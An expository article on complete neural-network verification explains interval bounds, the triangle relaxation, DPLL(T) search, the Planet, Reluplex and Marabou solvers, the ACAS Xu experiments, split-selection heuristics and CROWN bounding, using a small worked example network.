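# Constraint-based and abstraction-based complete verification of neural networks

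## The verification problem and the two families of solvers

Neural network verification means proving that a trained neural network has a stated property on every input in a given region, or finding an input in that region for which the property fails. Testing can only sample such a region, which usually contains infinitely many points. A verifier has to account for all of them, so it reasons about the network as a mathematical function. The methods come from program verification. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the beginnings of that field to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved a small factorial program correct. A verifier is complete if it always ends with a proof or a counterexample, given unlimited time and exact arithmetic. Two families of methods lead to complete verifiers, one that grew out of logical constraint solving and another that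 grew out of computing bounds on a program's possible values.

### Networks, properties and verdicts

A feed-forward network computes its output one layer at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result z through an activation function. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron is active and outputs z if z is above zero; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. The output layer often has no ReLU. Because each ReLU has two linear pieces, the whole network is a piecewise linear function, which divides the input space into regions and is linear on each.

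People train networks to recognise cats in images because nobody has a mathematical definition of what makes an image show a cat. For the same reason, such a classifier cannot be verified against a full description of its task. Verification instead uses a narrower property, which consists of an input condition that defines a region and an output condition that must hold everywhere in that region. Albarghouthi gives a much-studied example from aviation. A collision-avoidance network assigns a score to each possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. One property requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1500 whenever an intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and far slower than the aircraft.

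Most of the literature, though, concerns local robustness. A network is locally robust at a correctly labeled image c if it gives the same label to every image x whose pixels each differ from those of c by at most a small radius ε. The input condition is written ‖x − c‖∞ ≤ ε, and the output condition is that the score of the correct class exceeds the score of every other class. Both conditions consist of linear inequalities, which matters for the solvers. A proof covers only the box of images around c, so it doesn't show that the network is robust at other images in the data set.

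A verifier searches for an input that satisfies the input condition, the equations of the network and the negation of the output condition all at once. SAT (satisfiable) means that such an input exists, and it is a counterexample to the property. UNSAT means that none exists, so the property holds. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound, but completeness takes a lot of computation.

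### A network small enough to verify by hand

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate their verifier, NeuralSAT, on a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

x3 = ReLU(−0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1)

x4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

x5 = −x3 + x4 − 1

The inputs range over x1 ∈ [−1, 1] and x2 ∈ [−2, 2]. Let z3 and z4 be the sums inside the two ReLUs. The property x5 > 0 is false for this network, because at the input (−1, 2), z3 = 2.5 and z4 = 0, so x5 = −3.5. Duong and colleagues prove that x5 ≤ 0. The stricter property x5 ≤ −0.25 also holds, because the maximum of x5 is −0.5, which the network reaches at (1, 2) with x3 = 1.5 and x4 = 2. This property is a better test case than x5 ≤ 0 because the methods that need little computation fail to prove it.

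Interval arithmetic requires the least computation of these methods. It carries a lower and an upper bound for each quantity through the network. The lower bound of a weighted sum uses the end of each input's interval that makes its term smallest, and the upper bound uses the end that makes it largest. So z3 lies between −0.5 − 1 + 1 = −0.5 and 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5, and z4 lies between −1 − 2 − 1 = −4 and 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends gives x3 ∈ [0, 2.5] and x4 ∈ [0, 2]. The upper bound on x5 combines the smallest x3 with the largest x4, which gives −0 + 2 − 1 = 1, and the lower bound is −2.5 + 0 − 1 = −3.5.

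The bound x5 ≤ 1 is correct but too loose to show whether the property x5 ≤ −0.25 holds. It is loose because it combines x3 = 0 with x4 = 2, and no input produces both. Only the input (1, 2) gives x4 = 2, and there x3 is 1.5. Wherever x3 is 0, x4 is also 0. Interval arithmetic keeps a separate range for each neuron and does not record how the neurons depend on the same inputs. Albarghouthi illustrates this problem with a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic returns the range from −1 to 1.

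### Fixing the neuron states

If we instead fix which neurons are active, each ReLU becomes a linear function (z if active, 0 if inactive) together with a linear inequality on z that restricts the input to the region where the neuron has that state. The list of states is called an activation pattern, and the example has four such patterns.

| x3 | x4 | x5 becomes | Largest value in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
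| active | active | 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 3 | −0.5, at (1, 2) |
| active | inactive | 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 − 2 | −1, for instance at (1, −1) |
| inactive | inactive | −1 | −1 |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 − 2 | none: no input has this pattern |

The last row is empty because an inactive x3 requires x2 ≤ x1 − 2 and an active x4 requires x2 > 1 − x1, which together force x1 above 1.5, outside the input region. The other three rows stay below −0.25, so the table is a complete proof of the property.

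Finding the largest value in each row is a linear program, which means maximising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The two pieces of a ReLU agree at z = 0, so the program can include that boundary in both cases. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, and are usually solved with the simplex method, which George Dantzig developed in 1947. Verifiers often need only a feasible point. To look for one, simplex starts from an assignment that satisfies all the equations, picks a variable that violates one of its bounds, and corrects it by shifting another variable. It repeats this until every bound holds or no permitted shift can correct the violated bound, in which case the constraints have no solution.

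So each pattern is easy to handle, but there can be too many of them. Each neuron doubles the maximum number of patterns, so n neurons give up to 2^n. A network with 300 ReLUs, tiny by current standards, could have about 2 × 10^90. Many of these will be empty, like the fourth row above, but a solver still has to find out which.

The verification problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that avoids exponential growth in every case. The proof of hardness translates 3-SAT, the standard hard problem about Boolean formulas, into networks, so a fast verifier for all networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly. An input of 1 stands for true and 0 for false, so 1 − x expresses "not x". For a clause of three literals with values q1, q2 and q3, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. The sum of these values over all m clauses can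 reach m if and only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. Because the inputs are real numbers, the translation must also keep them close to 0 or 1. For each input x in [0, 1], two more ReLUs compute ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), and requiring the result to be at least ε/2 confines x to within ε/2 of 0 or of 1. The target for the sum is set slightly below m to allow for inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1.

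The other half, membership in NP, requires a short certificate that a counterexample exists. The counterexample itself can serve as the certificate, since one can check it by running the network on it, but this argument needs a polynomial bound on the size of the counterexample's representation. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) points out that without a bound, guessing real numbers is not even an effective procedure. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves the polynomial bound. One can also use the activation pattern, which takes n bits and can be checked with a single linear program.

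*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* shows that the problem stays NP-hard even with just one layer and simple input and output conditions, and the expanded version extends this result to networks in which every activation is a ReLU. These results concern the worst case. Duong and colleagues are encouraged by Boolean satisfiability, where solvers face the same exponential worst case but still handle large industrial problems. In practice, a verifier's performance depends on how many of the 2^n patterns it can rule out without checking each one.

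### Stable neurons and the triangle relaxation

Bounds on the neurons' inputs can rule out some of the cases. If the lower bound l on a neuron's input z is at least 0, the ReLU equals z on the whole region. If the upper bound u is at most 0, the ReLU equals 0. Such a neuron is stable and needs no case distinction. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, doubles the number of cases. Albarghouthi describes two ways to use this: running a fast bounding method before the slower search, or training the network so that most of its ReLUs are stable. In the example, z3 ∈ [−0.5, 2.5] and z4 ∈ [−4, 2], so both neurons are unstable and the bounds rule out no cases.

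For an unstable neuron the graph of the ReLU between l and u is a bent line. No system of linear inequalities describes a bent line exactly, because the solutions of such a system always form a convex set. The triangle relaxation replaces the bent line by the smallest convex region that contains it. For output x and input z, the region consists of the points with

x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, and x ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

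The two lower inequalities extend the two pieces of the ReLU. The upper one bounds the output by the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which gives x4 ≤ (z4 + 4)/3 and x3 ≤ 2.5(z3 + 0.5)/3.

Replacing the ReLUs with triangles lets one linear program cover the entire input region without fixing any ReLU's state. On the example, its maximum is x5 = 0, at x1 = 1, x2 = −1, x3 = 0 and x4 = 1. This bound is tighter than the interval bound of 1 because the program accounts for the inputs that x3 and x4 share. It proves x5 ≤ 0 without any search, but it does not prove x5 ≤ −0.25. The program's solution is not a counterexample to x5 ≤ −0.25 either, because at (1, −1) the real network has z4 = −1, so x4 = 0 and x5 = −1. The value x4 = 1 lies inside the triangle but off the graph of the ReLU.

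The triangle is already the tightest convex region for a single ReLU, and the bounds on z3 and z4 are exact, so relaxing each neuron separately cannot give a tighter result. To improve on it, a verifier has to relax several neurons jointly or split the problem into cases.

### DPLL(T) in outline

DPLL(T) is a general method for searching through cases without checking every one. DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, is a search procedure for Boolean formulas from the early 1960s. DPLL(T) extends it to formulas whose basic statements belong to some theory T, in this case linear inequalities over the real numbers. Programs that use it are called SMT solvers, for "satisfiability modulo theories". A Boolean search handles the either-or choices, and a theory solver, such as simplex, checks whether a given set of inequalities can all hold at once. For a ReLU network, the search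 needs one Boolean variable per neuron, which is true if the neuron is active.

On the example, the theory solver holds the input bounds, the equations and the negated property x5 > −0.25. Suppose the search first guesses that x4 is inactive. The theory solver finds that with x4 = 0 and x3 ≥ 0, x5 is at most −1, which contradicts x5 > −0.25. The search backtracks, withdrawing the guess, so x4 must be active, that is, x1 + x2 > 1. It then propagates, drawing the conclusions that follow without another guess. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 must be above 0, so z3 is above −0.5 + 0 + 1 = 0.5 and x3 must be active. The theory solver finds that x5 is then at most −0.5, which again contradicts the negated property. No guess remains to withdraw, so the result is UNSAT.

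The solver needed only two checks for four patterns because it tested a partial assignment. Once it had ruled out x4 = 0, the state of x3 no longer mattered. In the basic version of the algorithm in Albarghouthi's textbook, the Boolean search proposes an assignment and, if it fails, rules out only that assignment, which could mean one check per pattern in this example. Modern solvers also identify which decisions caused a failure and record them in a conflict clause, a rule that forbids the same combination in the rest of the search.

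### The two families

Constraint-based verifiers encode the network and the negated property exactly as constraints, then search over neuron states with a solver. Albarghouthi credits the first such encoding to Pulina and Tacchella in 2010. The solver may be an SMT solver or a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. In a mixed-integer encoding, each unstable ReLU gets a variable a that is 0 or 1, with the inequalities x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ ua and x ≤ z − l(1 − a). Setting a = 1 forces x = z, and a = 0 forces x = 0. If a can also take any value between 0 and 1, the four inequalities describe exactly the triangle, so a mixed-integer solver that begins by dropping the whole-number requirement starts from the triangle relaxation. Because the encoding is exact, a constraint-based verifier is complete if its search is exhaustive,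 but the number of possible combinations of neuron states makes that search difficult. In 2021 Albarghouthi wrote that these methods could handle networks with up to around a hundred thousand ReLUs.

Abstraction-based verifiers push a simple shape containing all the inputs through the network to obtain a shape that contains all the outputs and perhaps other points. The shape can be a box of intervals, a zonotope (which has parallel opposite faces but, unlike a box, can be slanted) or a general polyhedron, in increasing order of precision and computation. If the enlarged output set satisfies the property, so does the network. If not, the result may be a false alarm, as with the point (1, −1) above. To become complete, such a verifier adds branch and bound. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes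 this as divide and conquer: bound the problem, run the network on any suspected counterexample to check whether it is real, and if not, split the problem and repeat on the parts. Neuron splitting separates the case where a ReLU is active from the case where it is inactive, and input splitting divides the input region into smaller ones. Each split leaves less to approximate. With neuron splitting the process must end, because once every ReLU's state is fixed, no approximation remains and a linear program settles the case exactly. According to Albarghouthi, methods without splitting had reached networks of up to a million neurons by 2021, but this figure is not directly comparable with the hundred thousand ReLUs above, because those methods may return no verdict.

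Albarghouthi organises his textbook around the division between constraint-based and abstraction-based verification. He equates constraint-based with complete verification and abstraction-based with approximate verification, and mentions combining bounds with search only as a topic he leaves out. Later systems mix the two approaches. Constraint solvers use interval bounds to remove stable neurons before searching, and the search tree produced by neuron splitting is much the same as the tree of decisions in DPLL(T). Zhang and colleagues list both α,β-CROWN, which comes from bounding methods, and Marabou, which comes from SMT solving, as branch-and-bound tools. NeuralSAT is a DPLL(T) solver whose theory solver computes its bounds by over-approximation.

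## How Planet, Reluplex and Marabou solve the problem with linear constraints

A general-purpose SMT solver has to try too many combinations of neuron states on all but very small networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that even earlier dedicated tools had only handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Two solvers from 2017, Planet and Reluplex, could handle much larger networks. Planet keeps the Boolean search of an SMT solver but checks its guesses with a better linear program. Reluplex extends the simplex method to handle ReLUs directly, and Marabou builds on Reluplex.

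### Planet: a Boolean search checked by a linear program

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduces Planet, which connects a modified version of the SAT solver Minisat to the linear programming solver GLPK. Minisat searches over the neuron states. Planet also supports max-pooling neurons, which output the largest of their inputs and are common in image classifiers. The state of a max-pooling neuron is which of its inputs is largest.

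Before the search starts, Planet computes bounds for every neuron with interval arithmetic and builds the triangle relaxation from them. It then minimises and maximises each neuron's value subject to these linear constraints. Tighter bounds give narrower triangles, so Planet repeats this until the bounds hardly change. The linear program also contains the negated property, so the bounds only have to hold for inputs that might be counterexamples. This means they can be tighter than the exact bounds for the whole input region.

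On the running example, this proves x5 ≤ −0.25 without any search. A counterexample must satisfy −x3 + x4 − 1 > −0.25, so x4 must exceed x3 by more than 0.75. The triangles give x4 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 3)/3 and x3 ≥ −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1, so x2 < 5x1 − 4.5. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 must be below 0.5. Then z4 = x1 + x2 − 1 is also below 0.5, down from its earlier upper bound of 2. In the next round, the narrower triangle keeps x4 below 0.5, but a counterexample requires more than 0.75, so the linear program has no solution. The plain triangle relaxation could only prove x5 ≤ 0 because its bounds on z4 had to hold for all inputs. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) runs Planet on a different toy network, where it also finishes before calling the SAT solver.

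Harder problems require a search over neuron states. Each time the SAT solver is about to choose another state, Planet checks whether the linear program is still feasible with the states chosen so far and the triangle relaxation of each undecided ReLU. If it is infeasible, no choice of states for the remaining neurons can satisfy the constraints, so Planet records a conflict clause.

Ehlers observed that often only a few of the current states cause the conflict. A clause that forbids just that combination rules out more of the search space than one that forbids the full list, so Planet uses elastic filtering to find a shorter clause. It gives each current state a slack variable, which measures how far the solution may violate that state's constraints, and minimises a weighted sum of the slacks. It then makes the constraints with the largest slack strict again and repeats until the linear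 program becomes infeasible. The states whose constraints are strict by then contradict each other on their own, so the clause includes only those.

Suppose Planet had skipped the bound tightening on the example and guessed that x3 is active and x4 inactive. The linear program is then infeasible, since x4 = 0 gives x5 ≤ −1. When slack variables are added, the solution with the least slack satisfies the constraints on x3 and raises x4 to 0.75. Planet removes the slack from the constraints on x4, which makes the program infeasible again, and learns the clause "x4 is active". Without this filtering, the clause would have ruled out an inactive x4 only when x3 is active. Once x4 is active, the triangle's inequality x3 ≥ z3 keeps x5 at or below −0.5, so the next check ends the search without a decision on x3.

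Planet also reuses results from successful checks. It uses the linear-programming solver to find the solution with the smallest total ReLU output, in which many undecided ReLUs often have their correct values. Planet stores this set of states as feasible, so it doesn't have to solve another linear program if the search later chooses them. If some undecided ReLU still has a positive output in this solution, at least one of the undecided ReLUs must be active, and Planet can add that as a clause too (provided the max-pooling neurons have consistent values). After each guess, Planet also propagates interval bounds through the network to find states that follow from the ones already chosen. This takes time linear in the size of the network, which is much faster than solving a linear program.

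Ehlers describes Planet's Boolean search as having variables for the neuron states and adding learned clauses to its formula, which preserve the reason for a conflict across restarts. Planet's interval propagation is also a form of theory propagation, in which the theory solver infers further neuron states. Duong and colleagues later wrote that both Planet and Reluplex moved the case distinctions from the Boolean search into the theory solver, and that this strategy sacrifices clause learning, theory propagation and restarts. For Planet, this conflicts with Ehlers's description. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) also lists conflict analysis among Planet's ways of pruning the search. The weakness it identifies is that Planet has no specialised heuristic for choosing the next neuron, which Ehlers also acknowledges.

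The experiments with Planet don't show how much its learned clauses contributed. On 500 queries about a small vehicle-collision network, the SMT solver Yices and the mixed-integer solver Gurobi were too slow to be practical. Adding Planet's linear approximation to their input greatly improved both, and Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most queries. Much of the gain therefore came from the approximation.

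The other test used a simplified digit classifier with 1,341 nodes, including the input pixels. Planet took 1 minute 47 seconds to prove that changing pixel intensities by up to 8% (outside a fixed border) could not turn a particular 3 into a 4. At 12%, it found no answer in four hours, and its output showed that it was learning long conflict clauses, which rule out little of the search space. Planet could not handle the original, larger classifier because computing a single bound on one neuron took more than 30 minutes.

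### Reluplex: simplex with ReLU pairs

Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to put off case distinctions for as long as possible. It represents each ReLU by a pair of variables, z for its input and x for its output. During the search, their values may temporarily violate x = max(0, z), just as ordinary simplex lets variables temporarily violate their bounds.

The linear equations form a table, called the tableau, which expresses some of the variables (the basic ones) in terms of the others. The solver can only change non-basic variables directly, and the equations then determine the values of the basic ones. If a basic variable is outside its bounds, simplex swaps it with a non-basic variable from the same equation, which is called a pivot, and then brings it within its bounds.

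Reluplex adds two repair rules for a pair with inconsistent values. It can set the output x to max(0, z), or set the input z to the current value of x, provided x isn't negative. It pivots before changing a basic variable. Once all the bounds hold and every pair is consistent, it has found a real counterexample and returns SAT.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network that computes w = ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v). They ask whether w can lie between 0.5 and 1 for some v between 0 and 1. All variables start at 0, so w is too small and Reluplex sets it to 0.5. The two ReLU outputs must now sum to 0.5, so Reluplex raises the first one to 0.5. The input of that ReLU is still 0, which doesn't match its output, so Reluplex sets the input to 0.5 as well. That input equals v, so v becomes 0.5. The second ReLU now has the input −0.5 and the output 0, which is correct. Reluplex returns SAT without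 having had to decide whether a neuron was active.

No sequence of repairs can succeed in the running example, because the property is true and there is no counterexample. Suppose the solver has reached the solution of the triangle relaxation, with x1 = 1, x2 = −1, z3 = x3 = 0, z4 = −1, x4 = 1 and x5 = 0. Reluplex doesn't use the triangle, but this assignment also satisfies all of Reluplex's linear constraints, including the negated property x5 > −0.25. However, x4 should be 0 because z4 is negative. If Reluplex sets x4 to 0, x5 drops to −1 and violates its bound. If it sets z4 to 1 instead, x1 + x2 has to be 2, so x2 rises to 1. Then z3 becomes 1 while x3 is still 0, so the other pair is inconsistent. Setting x3 to 1 makes x5 equal −1 again, and setting z3 back to 0 returns x2 and z4 to −1, where the search started.

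Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair, including the pivots that prepare for them, and splits on the ReLU when the count reaches five. Katz and colleagues chose this threshold by experiment. In the example, splitting on x4 gives UNSAT, as it did in the DPLL(T) search of the previous section, because x5 is at most −1 if x4 is inactive and at most −0.5 if x4 is active.

Reluplex can avoid even this split with a third technique, which uses the equations in the tableau to derive new bounds as it runs. Here x4 = x5 + x3 + 1, and since x5 is above −0.25 and x3 is at least 0, x4 must be above 0.75. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so Reluplex doesn't need to split on it. On larger networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was enough for the derived bounds to determine the states of all the others.

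### The ACAS Xu experiment

The Reluplex paper tests the solver on networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers had trained 45 networks to replace it, which together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no manoeuvre needed) and for weak or strong turns to either side.

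General-purpose solvers performed poorly on networks of this size. On eight simple satisfiable queries across two networks, with a limit of four hours per query, the SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, and each took between 2 and 93 seconds. This is a small sample, though, and the Planet experiments suggest that Gurobi would have done better with a tighter encoding.

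The main experiment covered ten safety properties. Property 1 is the one from the previous section, about a distant and much slower intruder.

| Property | Result | Total time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | proved for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 109.6 hours | 1,522,384 |
| 2: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours | 372,903 |
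| 3: no "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead | proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
| 4: a second case of an intruder straight ahead | proved for 42 networks | 3.5 hours | 23,940 |
| 5, 6, 9, 10: consistent advice in one region, one network each | all proved | 5.4 to 50.1 hours each | 58,914 to 548,496 each |
| 7: no strong turn at large vertical separation, one network | timeout | – | – |
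| 8: "clear of conflict" or "weak left" only, one network | false | 11.1 hours | 116,697 |

Reluplex took an average of about 2 hours 40 minutes to verify property 1 for each network on which it succeeded. The maximum depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks for each property, ranged from 21 to 69, far below the 300 available ReLUs. The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the original table that simulations had also shown, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The violations of property 2 were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat the previous advice.

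Reluplex also checked local robustness around five inputs to one network, and the time this took depended heavily on the radius. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. These times are now mainly of historical interest, because several verifiers solved nearly all ACAS Xu queries within 15 minutes each in the experiments of Duong and colleagues.

### What splitting on demand gives up

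Reluplex treats a ReLU as a basic statement of the theory, like a linear inequality, so the Boolean engine has no neuron states to decide at the start. The theory solver passes a case distinction to the engine only when it fails to repair a ReLU's input and output values. This is called splitting on demand, and it is why Reluplex splits on so few neurons.

The disadvantage is that the solver learns little from contradictions. Suppose that neurons 12 and 40 can't both be active. A solver with a Boolean variable for every neuron can record this as a clause, and whenever it later makes neuron 12 active, it immediately infers that neuron 40 is inactive. If the case distinctions exist only as branches of the theory solver's search, closing a branch provides no information about other branches, so the solver may have to derive the same contradiction many times.

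Reluplex analyses conflicts to a limited extent. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the solver has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that already follows from the fifth. It can undo splits 8, 7 and 6 at once instead of trying their other branches. This back-jumping saves work at that point in the search, but the solver keeps no rule that it could apply elsewhere.

A SAT solver that has made poor early choices can restart with a different order because its learned clauses still exclude what it has already ruled out. Duong and colleagues point out that without these clauses, a restart only changes the order of the search. Their criticism fits Reluplex much better than it fits Planet. Splitting on demand doesn't strictly prevent clause learning, since the Boolean engine manages the splits and could in principle learn clauses about them. However, Reluplex used only a simple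 engine, and Katz and colleagues left more advanced conflict analysis to future work.

### Marabou

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex with its own simplex engine. Its developers had replaced or supplemented most of the original method by the time *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) described the second version.

One addition in Marabou is bounding by abstraction. Its network-level reasoner reconstructs the network's layers from the constraints and carries bounds through them. By default it uses the DeepPoly/CROWN method, which replaces each ReLU with linear upper and lower bounds and is also the basis of many abstraction-based verifiers. Marabou runs this analysis every time the search reaches a new state and passes the tighter bounds to the constraint solver. Reluplex derived its bounds one equation at a time from the tableau, without using the network's layered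 structure.

Marabou has also replaced the repair rules. Its default procedure, DeepSoI, is a version of the sum-of-infeasibilities method from convex optimisation. Reluplex repairs one pair at a time and may break another by doing so. DeepSoI adds up the violations of all the ReLUs and tries to bring the total down to 0 while keeping every linear constraint satisfied. A total of 0 means every ReLU has its correct value, so the assignment is a real counterexample. The total is not a convex function and a linear program can't minimise it directly, so DeepSoI uses a randomised search that calls a convex solver at each step. Wu and colleagues state that DeepSoI provably converges to a satisfying assignment if there is one, and that in practice it consistently outperforms the Reluplex procedure.

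In the running example, the point (1, −1) has a total violation of 1, because x4 is 1 and should be 0. Lowering x4 to 0.75 reduces the violation to 0.75 and puts x5 at −0.25, the edge of the permitted range. This is the smallest total of any point in the triangle relaxation. Because it is above 0, Marabou has to split, and it picks the neuron with the greatest estimated effect on the total. Here the whole violation comes from x4, and splitting on x4 proves the property.

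Much of the remaining speed-up comes from engineering. Marabou 2.0 introduces an extra variable a = x − z for each ReLU, with a ≥ 0. The neuron is active if a ≤ 0 and inactive if x ≤ 0, so a split changes one bound instead of adding an equation to the tableau. Wu and colleagues measured a reduction of more than 50% in the simplex engine's running time. The solver also no longer needs to save a copy of the tableau at every split.

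In split-and-conquer mode, Marabou can use several processors by dividing a query into independent parts, which it can divide again as it works. By default, it splits the input ranges for networks with at most ten inputs and splits on neurons for networks with more. Splitting the input ranges suits ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but is impractical for an image with hundreds of pixels because the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In portfolio mode, every processor instead works on the whole query with a different random seed, which makes use of the randomness in DeepSoI.

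Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications, using one processor core and a one-hour time limit. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median peak memory use was 57 megabytes, down from 604. Because the comparison measures all the changes together, it doesn't show how much DeepSoI or the abstraction contributed individually.

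Because Marabou accepts arbitrary linear constraints, it can also check properties that involve more than a single run of one network. To check whether a robot could get stuck in a loop, researchers encoded several copies of its control network, linked each copy's output to the next copy's input through the robot's movement, and required the last state to equal the first. Marabou found such loops in cases where gradient-based search had found none.

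Version 2.0 still lacked full clause learning. Its developers had reorganised how the solver saves and restores its state, partly to prepare for adding it.

### Choosing which neuron to split on

The order of the splits can matter as much as the speed of each check. In the running example, splitting on x4 first closes both branches with x3 still relaxed. If the solver splits on x3 first, the inactive branch closes, but in the active branch the point (1, −1) still satisfies the relaxation with x5 = 0, so the solver must also split on x4. On a network with hundreds of neurons, poor choices near the top of the tree make the solver repeat the same work in a very large number of branches.

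Marabou's rules for choosing which neuron to split include polarity, which prefers neurons whose input range is evenly balanced around zero, and pseudo-impact, which uses the estimated effect on the sum of infeasibilities. A user normally picks one rule for the entire run. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that chooses each split based on the current state of the search. The agent receives the bounds of the undecided neurons, their scores under the existing rules and some facts about the search tree, and it selects a neuron and which of that neuron's states to try first. The penalty for a split is the number of splits the solver then makes in the subtree, divided by 2^k − 1, the maximum for k undecided neurons. A choice that quickly closes the subtree therefore receives almost no penalty.

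Training from scratch didn't work, so the agent first imitated Marabou's existing rules and then improved on them by trial and error. Swisa and Katz trained one agent for the first four ACAS Xu properties on all 45 networks (180 queries) and another for 3,000 robustness queries on a single network, using about 5% of the queries for training in each case. The learned rules solved more queries than the fixed ones and reduced the average time by 5.88% to 56.20%, depending on the setting. Each agent took about two hours to train, so the method makes sense for many related queries about the same networks. The results don't show whether an agent trained on ACAS Xu would help with other networks.

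In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have Marabou simulate splits before choosing one, which requires no training. The method preselects ten neurons by polarity, simulates two levels of splitting for each, and counts how many other neurons become stable. If a split stabilises *a* neurons in one branch and *b* in the other, its score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). Balanced splits score higher: nine neurons in one branch and one in the other give about 0.8, while five in each give about 2.3. The simulations take time, and the method is most worthwhile near the top of the tree, where a good choice benefits every branch below.

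The simulations can also prove facts that hold whichever neuron the solver then chooses. If a neuron's input is at least 0 both when a second neuron is active and when it is inactive, the first neuron must be active throughout that part of the search, so Marabou can fix its state and never has to split on it. Davis and colleagues tested lookahead on digit classifiers with up to six layers of 256 neurons, on networks from computer systems and on properties defined by activation patterns. They report consistent speed-ups and up to 57% more solved queries in experiments with Marabou and α,β-CROWN.

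## How α,β-CROWN and nnenum verify by over-approximation and splitting

α,β-CROWN and nnenum verify mainly by over-approximation, splitting the problem only when the bounds are too loose. Marabou instead relies mainly on a constraint solver and uses over-approximation to supply the solver with bounds. α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds with matrix operations on a graphics processor (GPU) and works on thousands of subproblems at once. nnenum tracks sets of possible values through the network, using linear programs on ordinary processor cores. Huan Zhang's team began developing α,β-CROWN in 2020 (Wyllie, 2024, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*). nnenum comes from Stanley Bak's group at Stony Brook University.

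### Carrying a linear bound back to the inputs

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, the bounding method at the core of α,β-CROWN. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, CROWN uses two lines:

x ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) and x ≥ αz, with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. CROWN uses one lower line per neuron instead of the triangle's two lower edges. Setting α to 0 or 1 gives one of those edges, and values in between give a line between them.

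To find an upper bound on the output, CROWN starts at the last layer and works backwards. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. A neuron with a positive weight raises the output, so CROWN replaces it with its upper line. It replaces a neuron with a negative weight with its lower line. Stable neurons need no approximation. The result is a linear expression in the inputs to these ReLUs, each of which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. CROWN substitutes these sums and repeats the procedure until only the network's inputs remain. It then maximizes the expression over the box by setting each input to the top of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the bottom if it is negative.

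In the running example, x5 = −x3 + x4 − 1. Here x3 has a negative weight and x4 a positive one, so CROWN uses x3 ≥ αz3 and x4 ≤ (z4 + 4)/3:

x5 ≤ −αz3 + (z4 + 4)/3 − 1 = (1/3 + α/2)x1 + (1/3 − α/2)x2 − α

With α = 0, the maximum over the box is 1, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, which is no better than interval arithmetic. With α = 1, the maximum is 5/6 + 2/6 − 1 = 1/6. This bound is tighter because x2 raises both x3 and x4, which affect the output in opposite directions, so most of x2's effect cancels.

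CROWN also needs the bounds l and u for every hidden neuron. It computes them layer by layer, starting from the first, by treating each neuron as if it were the output. For m layers of n neurons, the total time grows as m²n³. Zhang, Weng and colleagues used CROWN to bound networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. CROWN can handle smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid because it needs only a line above and a line below the curve.

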